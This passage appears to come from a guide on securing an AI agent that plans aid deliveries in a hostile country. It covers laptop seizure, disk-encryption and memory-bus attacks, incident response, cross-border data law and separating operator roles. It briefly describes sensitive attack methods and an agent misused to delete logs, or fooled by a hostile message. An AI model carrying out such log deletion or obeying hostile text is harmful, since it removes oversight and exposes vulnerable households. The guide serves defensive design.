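The reviewers rated the damage as low to medium, but the missing inventory makes that rating uncertain. The journalist Seymour Hersh claimed in 2010 that American officials didn't understand the full loss until late 2008. The Intercept points out that Hersh didn't explain why anyone connected the later evidence to the aircraft.

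The relief organisation would repeat the Navy's mistake if it relied on an operator to wipe a laptop at a checkpoint. She may have only seconds, and trying could endanger her. It is safer to leave unnecessary data at head office and keep a list there of everything in each package.

The United States could quickly replace every key except the one that authenticated GPS data. That key had 250,000 users worldwide, and replacing it took nearly two weeks. Each of the relief organisation's laptops should have its own key, so that if one is seized, the organisation doesn't have to replace the keys on the others.

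### Biometric devices left behind or sold

US forces in Afghanistan and Iraq used portable devices to record people's fingerprints, irises and faces. Soldiers could then identify wanted people at checkpoints and control which local staff entered a base. After reports in 2021 that the Taliban had seized some of these devices, members of the Chaos Computer Club, a European hacker association, bought six at online auctions to see what someone could get from them.

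Reading the data on the US military biometric devices took little skill. *CCC captures U.S. military biometrics database* (linus, 2022) reports that none of the storage was encrypted and that a well-documented standard password opened the devices. One device held the names, fingerprints, iris scans and photographs of 2,632 people. Soldiers had last used it in mid-2012, somewhere between Kabul and Kandahar. Another, last used in Jordan in 2013, held data on US troops, according to Gizmodo.

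The researchers told the manufacturer, the Pentagon and the German military, which had also used the devices. The German military acknowledged the message, the Pentagon referred the researchers to the manufacturer, and the manufacturer did nothing. Two and a half months later, the researchers bought another device online.

These purchases prove that the data was easy to read, but not that the Taliban used it to find anyone. Other evidence suggests that they had the means to do so. *HIIDE and SEEK* (kantorkel, snoopy and starbug, 2024) cites reports from 2016 of biometric devices in Taliban hands, including one that a biometric system was used during a kidnapping in Kunduz. In 2007, a member of the US military had warned that a similar database in Iraq "becomes a hit list if it gets in the wrong hands".

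Nobody can replace a fingerprint the way the Navy could replace its keys. A family can change its address by moving, but only with great difficulty. The relief organisation can easily change the time and place of a delivery, so a seizure does less lasting harm if the package contains a meeting point instead of a home address. This won't work for people who can't leave home.

The device from Afghanistan still held its records a decade after its last use. Encryption would have made them harder to read, and erasing them when the device left service would have removed the risk. The relief organisation should erase old laptops before disposing of them and investigate any that are missing from its inventory.

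### Disk encryption and keys sealed to hardware

Disk encryption makes everything on a drive unreadable without a key, so its strength depends on where a laptop keeps that key. BitLocker, the disk encryption built into Windows, can seal the key to a Trusted Platform Module (TPM), a security chip that releases it only if measurements of the software that runs at startup match the expected values. Someone who moves the disk to another computer can't read it.

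Someone with the whole laptop has a better chance of reading the disk. If the laptop needs only the TPM to unlock its disk, it does so whenever anyone turns it on, and the thief then has to get past the login screen or find a flaw. Wavestone's *BitLocker Overview* (2026) describes how an attacker with about €140 of equipment can capture the key as it travels between chips. In May 2026, a researcher published YellowKey, a flaw that let anyone holding a Windows 11 laptop read the encrypted drive using a USB stick (Eclypsium, 2026). Microsoft released a patch in June. In July, it fixed another flaw that let someone with physical access bypass the encryption, according to The CyberSec Guru's *Windows BitLocker Zero-Day Allows Physical Bypass of Disk Encryption (CVE-2026-50661)*. Field laptops that rarely connect may wait longer for such patches than office laptops.

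A startup PIN gives much better protection, because the TPM won't release the key until someone enters it. Microsoft's *BitLocker countermeasures* adds that the TPM resists repeated guessing. After YellowKey, Microsoft recommended a PIN for high-risk devices, Notebookcheck reports. The researcher behind YellowKey claims to have an unpublished attack that also defeats the PIN. Soldiers may also force an operator to enter the PIN.

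The PIN protects a laptop only while it is off. When the laptop is running, its memory holds the disk key and any open records, and *YAVIN* (2026) lists several physical attacks that can extract data from memory. Operators should shut the laptop down before a journey rather than put it to sleep, because sleep mode keeps the memory powered. The agent then can't replan while the truck is moving, so the driver needs the route on paper or on a phone that holds nothing else.

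### Attestation and confidential computing

Before head office sends a new package, it can check whether anyone has altered the software on the receiving machine. Remote attestation does this in three steps:

1. The machine's security hardware measures the software that has loaded.
2. It signs the measurement with a key tied to a secret inside the hardware.
3. Head office checks the signature against the manufacturer's certificates and compares the measurement with the one it expects.

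Attestation identifies the software but doesn't prove that it is free of flaws. It also doesn't show who has the machine, so a soldier who seizes it and leaves the software unchanged could receive the next package. Because attestation requires a connection, head office can use it before and after an outage but not during one.

Confidential computing goes further by protecting data while a processor is using it. *AMD SEV-SNP* (Asad, McClurg and Woodhead, 2026) explains how AMD's version encrypts a virtual machine's memory with a key that the host's software never receives. A hosting company's administrator can't read the records through that software, but can still shut the virtual machine down.

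Confidential computing currently runs mainly on servers. According to *TEE Anchor* (Sakurai, 2026), Intel discontinued its version for consumer machines partly because it affected performance. The relief organisation could use confidential computing on a rented server but probably not on its field laptops.

The design also assumes that whoever physically holds the running machine won't attack the hardware. Asad and colleagues say explicitly that a cloud company's customers have to trust the company with the hardware, even though the design treats the company's software as hostile. If an armed group seizes the server, the design depends on that group not attacking the hardware.

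### The physical attacks of 2025

Researchers published three attacks in 2025 that showed how much depends on this assumption. Each uses a device placed between the processor and its memory.

| Attack | Researchers | Cost of device | Type of memory |
|---|---|---|---|
| Battering RAM | KU Leuven and Birmingham | Under €50 | DDR4 |
| WireTap | Georgia Tech and Purdue | Up to $1,000 | DDR4 |
| TEE.fail | Georgia Tech and Purdue | Under $1,000 | DDR5, the newer type |

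The figure for Battering RAM comes from KU Leuven. Keysight's *Security Highlight* (2025) puts the cost of the devices used in Battering RAM and WireTap at $50 to $1,000. *TEE.fail* (Chuang, Seto and colleagues, 2026) argues that hobbyists could build the TEE.fail device with second-hand parts. Earlier research put the cost of such equipment at about $170,000.

All three attacks exploit a weakness in how current server processors encrypt memory. If a program writes the same data to the same place twice, the encrypted version is the same both times. An observer can look for these repetitions and sometimes use them to work out the data, including secret keys.

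An opponent who seizes the relief organisation's server while it is running may therefore be able to extract its secrets, even with confidential computing turned on. The attack still takes skill and time, so a soldier at a checkpoint is unlikely to manage it, but a government laboratory probably could. If the server was off when it was seized and its disk key wasn't available, the opponent has to get past the disk encryption first.

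TEE.fail also undermines attestation. Chuang and colleagues extracted a signing key from a fully updated Intel machine and used it to sign false reports for software running without protection. An opponent could do the same with their own machine, without seizing anything from the relief organisation. If head office accepted any report with a valid Intel signature, it might send household records to that machine.

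The manufacturers replied that they had never promised to stop such attacks. Intel said that WireTap and Battering RAM were outside the scope of its memory encryption and that it wouldn't issue a vulnerability number. It noted that some newer processors have a mode that adds protection against attacks like Battering RAM. Intel kept the same position in October in *TEE.fail* (2025). In *Compromising Trusted Execution Environments through DDR5 Memory Bus Interposition* (2025), AMD also said that it planned no fixes.

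AMD has made some exceptions. Its *SEV Firmware Arbitrary Code Execution* lists updates from December 2025 for a different attack that requires physical access, although AMD considered that attack out of scope too. But Intel told Chuang and colleagues that an update can't fix the weakness behind TEE.fail on existing Intel processors. Sakurai considers waiting for a robust hardware fix unrealistic as of 2026.

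Sakurai proposes instead that each organisation vouch for its own machines. The organisation signs a certificate for the permanent identification number of every processor it owns. During attestation, head office checks that the processor's number matches one of those certificates. An opponent's own machine would fail this check because the organisation never signed a certificate for it. In Sakurai's tests on Intel processors, the extra check took about 5 milliseconds.

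The organisation can also cancel a certificate itself, which is faster than waiting for the manufacturer to act on a report of a compromised machine. But Sakurai's design doesn't cover opponents with physical access to the organisation's own machines. A seized server would keep passing the check until someone at head office learned of the seizure and cancelled its certificate.

### The first hour after a seizure

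Any operator or approver should be able to declare a seizure without proof or permission. A false alarm delays some deliveries and means setting up a laptop again, while waiting an hour could give an opponent time to use the credentials and find the households.

Outages make seizures hard to detect, because a laptop goes silent in both cases. Each field team could phone head office at fixed times over a different network, for example by satellite phone. If a team missed two calls in a row, the approver on duty would declare a seizure. If every channel is down, head office may not know what has happened for days, and the size of the package is then the main limit on the loss.

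For the relief organisation, the first hour might go like this:

| Minutes | Who acts | What they do |
|---|---|---|
| 0 to 5 | Anyone who learns of the seizure | Declares it to the approver on duty, who records the time of last contact |
| 5 to 10 | First approver | Cancels the laptop's identity and hardware certificate, so that it can't get new tokens |
| 10 to 20 | First approver | Cancels its refresh tokens, then its access tokens, then the operator's mailbox and other logins |
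| 5 to 20 | Second approver | Suspends the deliveries in the package, withholds further day codes and alerts the drivers |
| 20 to 60 | The other five operators | Warn households, starting with those due for the next delivery |
| 20 to 60 | Both approvers | List what the opponent may have read and search the logs for use of the laptop's credentials |

If an operator's access is cancelled while soldiers are holding her, they may realise that head office knows. That could put her in more danger, so the organisation should agree with its operators beforehand whether anything could justify delaying the cancellation. Someone with no role in this procedure should also be free to work on her release.

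The size of the package determines how long the warnings take. If each call takes two minutes, five operators can make 150 calls an hour. They could warn 200 households in 80 minutes, but 600 would take four hours. Some households won't have a phone, and a text message about aid could endanger a family if the wrong person reads it. The organisation should therefore ask each household at registration how to reach it safely.

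Head office should assume that the opponent has read:

- every record in the package, plus any from earlier packages that the laptop may not have erased
- the agent's memory, logs and unsent messages
- the operator's email and contacts, including drivers and partner charities
- anything the laptop's credentials could open between the last contact and the moment of cancellation

The last item can be much larger than the package. If the last contact was ten hours before anyone declared the seizure, someone needs to check the logs for all ten hours. A remote command to erase the laptop is worth sending, but it works only if the laptop connects, and an opponent can keep it offline.

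If the laptop was off and had a startup PIN, the opponent may never read the disk. Head office should still cancel every credential, because replacing them takes little effort. Warning all 600 families is harder to justify in that case, because it may frighten people into leaving home. A reasonable compromise is to warn the households due a delivery in the next day, move the other deliveries, and warn everyone if the opponent is also holding the operator who knows the PIN.

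If the opponent returns the laptop, staff shouldn't reconnect it, even if it passes attestation. A specialist can examine it for signs of tampering, but the team should keep working on a different machine with new keys.

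## Deploying across borders

An opponent can get data without seizing the server if it can order a company to hand the data over. The relief organisation keeps its household database abroad, out of the local ministry's direct reach. But planning one batch of deliveries can involve companies in several other countries, and each country may have legal power over someone who can open the data.

### One batch, hop by hop

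*When AI Agents Travel* (Chizhik, 2026) recommends checking an agent's work one hop at a time. A hop is any step in which the agent passes data to a tool, model or service in another region, at another company or for another purpose. Chizhik warns that running the model in the EU is of little use if the agent also sends real names to an American ticketing system.

Suppose the organisation in the invented case is Danish, and an operator asks the agent to replan batch 7 because a bridge has closed. The table shows a common arrangement that omits most of the tighter designs from earlier sections.

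| Hop | Data sent | Where it goes | Who could compel disclosure there |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. The operator makes her request | Her name and the batch number | Head office's server in Denmark | Danish authorities |
| 2. The agent looks up the households | 20 record numbers out, 20 addresses back | The database in Denmark | Danish authorities |
| 3. The agent prompts the model | 20 addresses and a road report | A US company's data centre in Ireland | Irish authorities, and US authorities through the parent company |
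| 4. The agent asks for a route | 20 map positions | A mapping company in the United States | US authorities |
| 5. The agent texts the driver | 20 stops | A telephone company in the country of operation | The local government |
| 6. Software writes the log | Copies of every tool result | A hosting company in the capital | The local government |
| 7. Software backs up the database overnight | 40,000 records | A backup company in Canada | Canadian authorities |
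| 8. An outside engineer repairs a database fault | Up to 40,000 records on a screen | India | Indian authorities |

The work involves six countries. The two largest exposures, the backup and the repair (hops 7 and 8), never appear among the agent's tool calls, so they would be missing from the record Chizhik wants of every call's region, purpose and type of data. The organisation has to find them by asking its suppliers where they keep copies and who repairs their systems.

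Chizhik suggests recording three real runs and labelling each hop. A good test is whether staff can then work out within 15 minutes which personal data was where at each step.

### Why local storage settles only one question

The last column of the table depends on where the disks are, who can open the data remotely, who holds the encryption keys, and which states can give orders to the provider. Suppose the organisation asks its Canadian backup company to move the backup to a data centre in Denmark.

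| Question | Backup in Canada | Backup moved to Denmark |
|---|---|---|
| Where are the disks? | Canada | Denmark |
| Who can open the data remotely? | The company's engineers in Canada | The same engineers |
| Who holds the keys? | The company | The company |
| Which states can give the company orders? | Canada | Canada and Denmark |

The move improves only the first answer, and it lets a second state give the company orders. To change the other answers, the organisation would have to restrict the engineers' access, keep the keys at head office, or choose a different company.

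The CLOUD Act of 2018, a US law, makes the last question especially important. It requires communications and cloud providers under US jurisdiction to produce data in their "possession, custody, or control", wherever they store it. The law grew out of a dispute in which Microsoft refused to comply with a US warrant for emails it kept in Dublin. An appeals court agreed with Microsoft in 2016 that the older law didn't cover those emails, and Congress changed the law while the case was before the Supreme Court.

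The authorities still need a warrant or other legal order, which the provider can contest. The provider may also argue that a foreign subsidiary, rather than the parent company, controls the data. But an Irish address doesn't by itself put the prompt in hop 3 out of the authorities' reach. Deleting prompts immediately helps more, since the provider can't produce text it no longer has.

### When remote access counts as a transfer in the EU

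The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) covers the Danish organisation's records even though the households live elsewhere, because the organisation handles them as part of its work in the EU. The regulation restricts transfers of personal data to other countries but doesn't define a transfer. The European Data Protection Board (EDPB), which represents the EU's data protection authorities, supplies a definition in the EDPB's *Guidelines 05/2021 on the Interplay between the application of Article 3* (2023). All three of these conditions must hold:

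1. The GDPR applies to the sender's handling of the data.
2. The sender gives the data, or access to it, to a separate organisation.
3. That organisation is outside the European Economic Area, which consists of the EU, Iceland, Liechtenstein and Norway.

The guidelines give 12 examples, several of which resemble the relief case:

| Event | Transfer? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| An employee opens a household record in the field | No | She is part of the organisation |
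| A separately registered local charity opens it | Yes | It is another organisation |
| The engineer in India sees it on a screen | Yes | Remote access is enough |
| The US company's Irish subsidiary processes a prompt | No | The recipient is in the EU |
| The subsidiary gives that prompt to US authorities | Yes | The data leaves at that point |

The second row matters because a government may require a foreign relief organisation to register a local branch as a separate body. The agent's tools and the operators' work would stay the same, but each lookup by a local operator could become a transfer.

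A transfer of personal data out of the EU needs a legal basis, such as a European Commission decision that the other country protects data adequately, or a set of standard contract clauses. In 2023 the Commission adopted such a decision for US companies that join the EU–US Data Privacy Framework. The EU's General Court rejected a challenge to it in September 2025, and the challenger appealed. The EU's highest court struck down the framework's two predecessors, so a deployer should check the framework's status and have contract clauses ready. But contract clauses don't bind a foreign government, and a deployer that can't ensure protection essentially equivalent to the EU's has to stop the transfer.

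Even when nothing counts as a transfer, the organisation remains responsible for the data's security. The EDPB notes that an employer may conclude that staff can't take laptops into certain countries. The relief organisation would have to justify its field packages on security grounds.

Some humanitarian bodies have immunities under international law. In comments on a draft of the guidelines, the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC, 2022) objected that the text seemed to treat international organisations like private companies, which would conflict with their immunities. The final version states that the GDPR doesn't override international law on such immunities. An ordinary charity has no such protection and can't assume that humanitarian work exempts it from the GDPR.

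### Who may receive Americans' data

The US Data Security Program limits access to Americans' sensitive data by six "countries of concern" (China, Cuba, Iran, North Korea, Russia and Venezuela) and by people and companies tied to them. Its rules focus more on who can access the data than on where the server is. The program took effect on 8 April 2025, and its audit and reporting duties followed in October.

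The rule's text, which the US Department of Justice published in January 2025, calls these people and companies "covered persons". They include:

- foreign companies based in a country of concern, or at least 50% owned by such a country or by covered persons
- foreign employees and contractors of those companies or governments
- foreign individuals who live mainly in a country of concern
- anyone the Attorney General designates

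A company in Singapore can be a covered person if a Chinese company owns half of it. A Russian citizen who lives in France usually isn't one, unless she works for a covered company.

The rule applies above certain amounts, counted over 12 months:

| Type of data | Threshold |
|---|---|
| Human genomes | More than 100 people |
| Fingerprints, faces and other biometric identifiers | More than 1,000 people |
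| Location to within 1,000 metres | More than 1,000 devices |
| Health or financial records | More than 10,000 people |
| Certain linked identifiers, such as a name with a passport number | More than 100,000 people |

If a collection mixes these types, the lowest threshold among them applies.

The households in the relief case aren't American, so the rule doesn't cover their records, but it might cover records of the charity's donors. Suppose a sister charity in the United States has an agent that sends 1,000 donors' payment histories to a translation company in Hong Kong every month, with different donors each time. The rule treats Hong Kong as part of China, and the total passes the 10,000-donor threshold in the eleventh month. An enforcement point that checks each file separately wouldn't detect this, so it needs to keep a running count for each recipient.

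Selling bulk data to covered persons, or licensing access to it, is illegal. Contracts with suppliers, employees and investors are generally legal if the American side meets security requirements from CISA, the US cybersecurity agency, although bulk genomic data remains off limits. The requirements cover the organisation's systems and policies as well as the data itself. For the data, an organisation has to combine measures such as these so that covered persons can't get at it:

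- collecting less data and masking parts of it
- encryption
- privacy-enhancing technologies
- denying access

It must also keep records, check its suppliers and have an independent audit every year. The department estimated the cost at about $32,380 a year for a small firm and $400,460 for the largest ones, but it had little data. Audits and record-keeping have high fixed costs, so the burden could be much heavier for a small charity relative to its income.

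The rule also covers encrypted data. In one of the rule's examples, an American cloud provider hires technicians in a country of concern who can open a genetics clinic's files only in encrypted form, and the arrangement is still illegal. In another, an American company stores genetic data with a foreign cloud company that isn't a covered person, and that company hires database staff who live in a country of concern. The rule permits this unless the American company arranged it to evade the restrictions. A deployer that wants to keep such staff away from its data therefore has to require that in its contract with the cloud company.

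The Department of Justice's *Data Security* page lists an April 2025 correction to the rule and answers to common questions, last updated in September 2025. The rule was still in eCFR's *Title 28*, part of the government's online collection of regulations, in July 2026. It has 11 exemptions, so a deployer near a threshold should get legal advice.

### China's rules on foreign requests

In the translation by Stanford University's DigiChina project (*Translation*, 2021), Article 35 of China's Data Security Law requires organisations and individuals to cooperate when Chinese police or security agencies lawfully obtain data for national security or a criminal investigation. Article 36 forbids organisations and individuals in China from giving data stored there to foreign courts or law enforcement agencies without official approval.

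| Violation | Fine for the organisation | Fine for the staff responsible |
|---|---|---|
| Refusing Chinese authorities | 50,000 to 500,000 yuan | 10,000 to 100,000 yuan |
| Giving data to foreign authorities without approval | 100,000 to 1 million yuan | 10,000 to 100,000 yuan |
| The same, with serious consequences | 1 million to 5 million yuan | 50,000 to 500,000 yuan |

Storing data in China gives it some protection from foreign courts but leaves it open to Chinese security agencies. Fines on individual staff give a local manager a personal reason to refuse an instruction from head office.

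Jones Day, a law firm, interprets Article 36 as covering multinational companies with operations in China (*China's New Data Security Law Restricts Cross-Border Transfers of Data*, 2021). Gibson Dunn (2021), another firm, notes that the law doesn't identify the authority that gives approval. The English versions also leave unclear how the law treats Hong Kong. DigiChina's translation refers to data stored in the "mainland territory", whereas the official English text, the National People's Congress' *Data Security Law of the People's Republic of China* (2021), has only "territory". The US rule counts Hong Kong as China in either case, so a deployer with a server there should ask a Chinese lawyer whether the Chinese law also applies.

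NPC Observer, a site that tracks Chinese legislation, lists the text adopted in June 2021 as the current version of the *Data Security Law of the People's Republic of China*.

### When two laws conflict

Suppose the relief organisation buys tents near Shanghai and stores the purchase records there with the Chinese subsidiary of a US cloud company. American investigators suspect the supplier of fraud, and a US court orders the parent company to produce the records. If the parent controls the records, the CLOUD Act requires it to comply even though they are stored in China. Article 36 forbids the subsidiary to hand them over without approval. The company may therefore face US penalties for refusing the order or a Chinese fine for complying with it.

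The company can ask the Chinese authorities for approval, ask the US court to narrow or delay the order, or urge the investigators to make their request through the Chinese government. Each option takes time and may fail. Copying the records out of China before anyone asks for them is also risky, because Article 31 of the same law restricts the export of "important data", with fines of up to 10 million yuan.

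In April 2026, China issued 20 articles of regulations to strengthen its rules against foreign laws and orders that it believes wrongly reach into its affairs (Xinhua, *China issues rules on countermeasures against foreign states' unlawful extraterritorial jurisdiction*, 2026). The lawyers Zheng, Ying and colleagues expect the regulations to give multinationals more clarity about conflicts between Chinese law and foreign court orders. The first order under the strengthened rules concerned US sanctions (Reed Smith, *China issues regulations on countering foreign improper extraterritorial jurisdiction*), so it offers little guidance on requests for data.

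A European organisation can face a similar conflict. In the last of the EDPB's examples, a Danish company uses an EU supplier whose foreign parent company is subject to a law that applies outside its home country. If the supplier obeys a foreign order against the Danish company's instructions, the supplier is itself responsible for that disclosure under EU law. The Danish company must still assess the risk before signing the contract.

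An agent makes these conflicts more dangerous because it can answer a request before a lawyer sees it. An email from a real prosecutor might lead it to fetch files stored in Shanghai and attach them to a reply. The organisation should send every request from an authority to a named person at head office and give the agent no tool for answering them.

### Design choices and their costs

| Choice | What it achieves | What it costs |
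|---|---|---|
| A separate instance in each region | Data stays in that region during normal work | More systems to update, and perhaps a smaller choice of models |
| Keys held elsewhere | The storage company can hand over only encrypted data | The service can't search or process the data, and losing the key means losing the data |
| No foreign fallback | A fault doesn't send data to a new country | Work slows or stops during the fault |
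| Sending the question to the data | Only the answer crosses the border | Each site needs its own software and staff |

A regional instance has to include the tools, caches, logs and backups as well as the model. Otherwise the agent's database may be in Denmark while its error reports go to the United States.

Holding the keys at head office is the easiest improvement for the Canadian backup. It cuts the number of readable records there from 40,000 to zero and requires no other change. The same measure can't protect the prompt in hop 3, because a language model hosted by someone else has to receive readable text. In separate recommendations, the EDPB accepts encryption for stored backups if a trusted party holds the keys. But it found no effective technical measure for cases where a foreign cloud company needs readable data and its government's powers go too far. The organisation therefore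 has to send the model less data. As suggested earlier, the agent can work with record numbers and rough locations.

Some services switch to another region automatically when a data centre fails. Chizhik recommends that the agent instead queue the work, pass it to a person or use a more restricted local model, and never call whatever endpoint is available worldwide. If the Irish data centre fails for half a day, five batches, or 100 deliveries, may have to wait. Switching to a data centre in another country would avoid the delay but send up to 100 households' addresses there. Ordinary route-planning software on the organisation's own server could avoid both the delay and the transfer. The organisation should turn off automatic switching in the provider's settings and then test the change, because instructions to the model don't affect where the provider sends a prompt.

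Sending the question to the data works best when the answer is small. Suppose the organisation also worked in two neighbouring countries, each of which required household records to stay in the country. An agent at head office could ask software in each country how many households need insulin. Only three numbers would cross the borders. The method is less useful for planning deliveries, because the driver needs the addresses. Small or overlapping counts can identify a family, so the earlier limits on custom counts apply here too.

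With these changes, head office encrypts the backup, the Indian engineer works on invented records, the log contains only record numbers, and the agent uses a downloaded map. The main remaining exposure is the text to the driver, which the telephone company in the country of operation can still read wherever the organisation puts its servers. An encrypted messaging app would hide the content from the telephone company, but not the fact that the driver received a message.

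### The case for and against data localisation

Data localisation means keeping data within one country, by choice or because the law requires it. Its supporters want their own courts and regulators to be able to inspect the machines, punish misuse and compensate victims. Those powers are much weaker when the company and its servers are abroad. Local storage can also keep a service running when an international cable fails or a foreign government imposes sanctions. These are good reasons for a hospital to keep its data in the country if the courts there are independent.

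One argument against localisation is that it often delivers less than its supporters expect. As the Canadian backup showed, a foreign company can keep its remote access, keys and duties to its home government after the disks move. Localisation also leaves fewer suppliers to choose from and requires more copies of each system, which a small organisation may maintain badly.

Local storage can also leave all the data exposed to a single disaster or invasion. Shortly before Russia's full-scale invasion in February 2022, Ukraine changed its law to allow government data to move to cloud services, and agencies then moved important data abroad. A strict localisation rule would have kept that data in Ukraine, where missiles or soldiers could reach it.

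In the relief case, the strongest objection to storing data locally is that the government could order the handover of any database in the capital. Encrypting the data and holding the keys abroad would protect a stored copy, but not a database that local software has to read. Where to store the data depends mainly on whom the people in the records have most reason to fear. A European patient may worry about a foreign intelligence agency, while a family receiving aid may worry about the local police.

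If the host country requires records to be stored locally, the organisation can't ignore the law, because its local staff could be arrested. It can collect less, for example by recording ration card numbers instead of names and meeting points instead of home addresses. It can also ask for an exemption in its agreement with the government. If neither makes the records safe enough to hand over, it may have to deliver aid without a central list.

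### When the AI provider withdraws

A deployer can comply with every data law and still lose access to its model, because AI companies decide which countries and customers they serve. In July 2024, OpenAI began blocking API access from countries it doesn't support, including China. In September 2025, Anthropic barred companies that are more than 50% owned by firms from unsupported regions, wherever those companies operate. A customer in Singapore could therefore lose service because of who owns it.

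For the relief organisation, the more likely problem is where its operators are. Head office may be in a supported country while the operators who use the agent are in an unsupported one. Sending their requests through Denmark might hide their location from the provider, but it could breach the contract and lead to a sudden suspension. Before deployment, the organisation should ask the provider in writing whether it permits this use and how much notice it would give before withdrawing service.

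New sanctions or a change of ownership could change whether a provider can serve a customer. The provider may also face conflicting pressures. White & Case's *China issues new countering improper extraterritorial jurisdiction regulations* advises companies to consider China's April 2026 regulations when deciding to suspend services. A provider that cuts off a Chinese customer to comply with US rules might therefore risk penalties in China, which makes its decisions harder for customers to predict.

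If replacing the provider took two weeks and staff couldn't plan the routes themselves, 2,800 deliveries would have to wait. A second provider reduces that risk, but the organisation needs to check that provider's locations, owners and terms in advance, or an emergency switch could send household data to a country nobody has approved. If both providers are American, they might also withdraw for the same legal reason. A model run on the organisation's own hardware is harder for a provider to withdraw, though it costs more to maintain and may be less capable. The organisation should practise a full day of deliveries with the substitute before it needs to switch.

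## Limiting the people who run the agent

The relief organisation can choose where to keep its servers, but its six local operators have to work where the deliveries are. If the agent has more access than the operators do, they can use its access too. Suppose an operator in the invented case is allowed to open only District 4's 5,000 records, but the agent's account can open the records for all eight districts. She can get the other 35,000 by asking the agent, and anyone who threatens her can get them through her.

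### The intersection rule

The remedy is to allow only what four sets of rights have in common:

allowed = operator's rights ∩ agent's rights ∩ task's rights ∩ place's rights

When the District 4 operator plans batch 7, her access rights cover 5,000 records, the agent's cover 40,000, and the task's cover 20. Her location determines whether she may open those 20.

| Request from the District 4 operator | Operator | Agent | Task | Place | Result |
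|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| An address in batch 7, from the district office | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Allowed |
| An address in District 6, from the district office | No | Yes | No | Yes | Refused |
| A District 4 address outside the batch | Yes | Yes | No | Yes | Refused |
| An address in batch 7, from a hotel abroad | Yes | Yes | Yes | No | Refused |

The check has to use facts that the model can't change. A signed token, such as one issued through a token exchange, can identify both the operator and the agent. The dispatch office supplies the batch, and the laptop's certificate and network connection indicate the place.

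Surapani and colleagues describe a similar arrangement, in which the service bases each access decision on both the agent and the user. They rate it the closest to checking everything of the three designs they compare, but it needs agents, identity providers and services to share standards. Many services can identify only the credential's holder. If the household database is one of them, every request appears to come from the agent, so the organisation has to apply the rule at an enforcement point in front of the database and block every other way in.

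The rule is hard to apply when no operator is present. Suppose the agent plans the next day's ten batches at 2 a.m. If the software treats a missing operator as someone with no rights, the job fails every night. If it skips that part of the rule, the job loses one of its four limits. The software could use the rights of whoever set up the schedule, but that person may have since moved to another district or left the organisation. It is safer to give the job its own identity, which can read only the records of the 200 households in the next day's batches. A named person should be responsible for this identity, and it should expire each month unless that person renews it.

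Access to the results of a scheduled job should also be limited. If the agent saves all ten route sheets in one folder, every operator can read the other districts' addresses in the morning. Each district's sheet should go to a folder that only that district's operators can open.

Some legitimate tasks need data that the operator is not allowed to see. For example, an operator who registers a family may have to check that no other district has already registered it. A strict rule against seeing that data blocks the search. The organisation could provide a separate tool that compares ration card numbers and returns only yes or no, with a daily limit on the number of checks.

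The rule is also useless if the operator can change the sets it compares, by creating batches or editing her own permissions.

### Separating the roles

Running an agent involves five roles, and the danger comes from certain combinations.

| Role | Who could hold it in the invented case | Never combine with |
|---|---|---|
| Instructing the agent | The 6 local operators | Approving, changing permissions, reading logs |
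| Approving batches and exceptions | The 2 approvers at head office | Instructing, reading logs |
| Changing permissions | Both approvers, acting together | Instructing, maintaining software, reading logs |
| Maintaining software | An engineer outside the country of operation | Changing permissions, reading logs |
| Reading logs | A board member or outside auditor | Every other role |

Someone who both instructs the agent and approves requests can authorise her own, and she can overlook her own misuse if she reads the logs of her own work. Nobody should be able to edit the logs, including the person who reads them.

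An engineer who can change the enforcement point's software can turn off its rules, whatever the permission list allows. A second person should therefore check and sign each change, and the servers should run only signed versions.

The people who instruct the agent have to be local. Local staff can also replace broken laptops and cables, because that work needs no access to records. The other roles belong outside the country, since each can affect more than one operator's data. An opponent could learn which operator deals with which households even from a log that contains only record numbers.

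Removing access should be easier than adding it, because access granted by mistake could expose a district, while access removed by mistake delays some deliveries. Any one approver should be able to cut off an operator or the whole agent immediately, but widening anyone's access should require two people.

In joint guidance, the Australian Cyber Security Centre and five partner agencies recommend similar divisions for agents. An agent shouldn't change its own privileges or be able to write to logs, and people should decide in advance which actions need approval. The agencies also recommend holding any request to delete logs until a person reviews it. That would have stopped the insider in their example, who asked a patching agent to clean up the firewall logs.

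### Two people or two shares

Sole control lets one person open the data or approve an action, while under two-person control, software requires a second person to agree first. The software can show both people the same request and record their names, which suits daily work such as approving exceptions. But anyone who can change the software can bypass the second person.

Secret sharing avoids that weakness by splitting the key itself. In a k-of-n scheme, n people each hold a share. Any k of them can recover the key, and fewer than k learn nothing about it. The cryptographer Adi Shamir published the standard method in 1979. For a 2-of-3 scheme, software takes the key S, picks a random number a, and calculates three shares:

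share x = S + a × x (mod p)

Here x is 1, 2 or 3, and "mod p" means the remainder after dividing by a prime number p. With S = 42, a = 60 and p = 97:

| Share | Calculation | Value |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 42 + 60 = 102 | 5 |
| 2 | 42 + 120 = 162 | 65 |
| 3 | 42 + 180 = 222 | 28 |

The holders of shares 1 and 2 can recover the key by doubling the first value and subtracting the second. This gives 2 × 5 − 65 = −55, and adding 97 gives 42. Someone with only share 1 knows that S + a leaves a remainder of 5 when divided by 97. For every possible key S from 0 to 96, exactly one value of a fits, so the share doesn't help them guess the key. Real keys use a far larger prime.

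Once two people have combined their shares, the whole key is on one machine, and whoever controls that machine can keep a copy of the key. Secret sharing therefore suits keys that staff rarely need, such as the one for the relief organisation's encrypted backup. After using that key, staff should encrypt the backup again with a new key.

The next table assumes that each holder has a 10% chance of giving in to an opponent during a year and a 10% chance of being unreachable when staff need the key. It treats the holders as independent.

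| Who can open the data | Opponent can open it | Staff can't open it |
|---|---|---|
| One person | 10% | 10% |
| Two people together | 1% | 19% |
| Any two of three | 2.8% | 2.8% |

Two-person control is the safest against coercion but locks staff out most often. The 2-of-3 scheme is a reasonable compromise. An opponent succeeds if at least two of the three holders give way. If each holder independently has a 10% chance of giving way, the probability of this is 3 × 0.1² × 0.9 + 0.1³ = 2.8%.

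The 1% figure is correct only if the two risks are unrelated. Suppose both people work in the organisation's local office. A raid would catch them together, and if half of each person's 10% risk comes from such a raid, the chance of losing both is at least 5%. If one of them moves outside the country, a local raid can get only one of the two approvals or shares.

No single place should hold enough shares to restore the backup. In a 2-of-3 scheme with only one share abroad, a raid could capture the two local ones. The organisation could give one share to its local coordinator, one to head office in Denmark and one to a lawyer in a third country. Since the local team never restores the backup, keeping all three abroad, in separate places, would be safer still.

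The six agencies suggest having several agents approve actions of moderate risk, and adding a person when the stakes are high. But if those agents use the same model and read the same hostile message, the same trick may fool all of them.

### When staff can't comply with a demand

These limits protect households but may endanger the operator. Armed men who demand the full list may not believe that she can't open it, and may hurt her to make sure.

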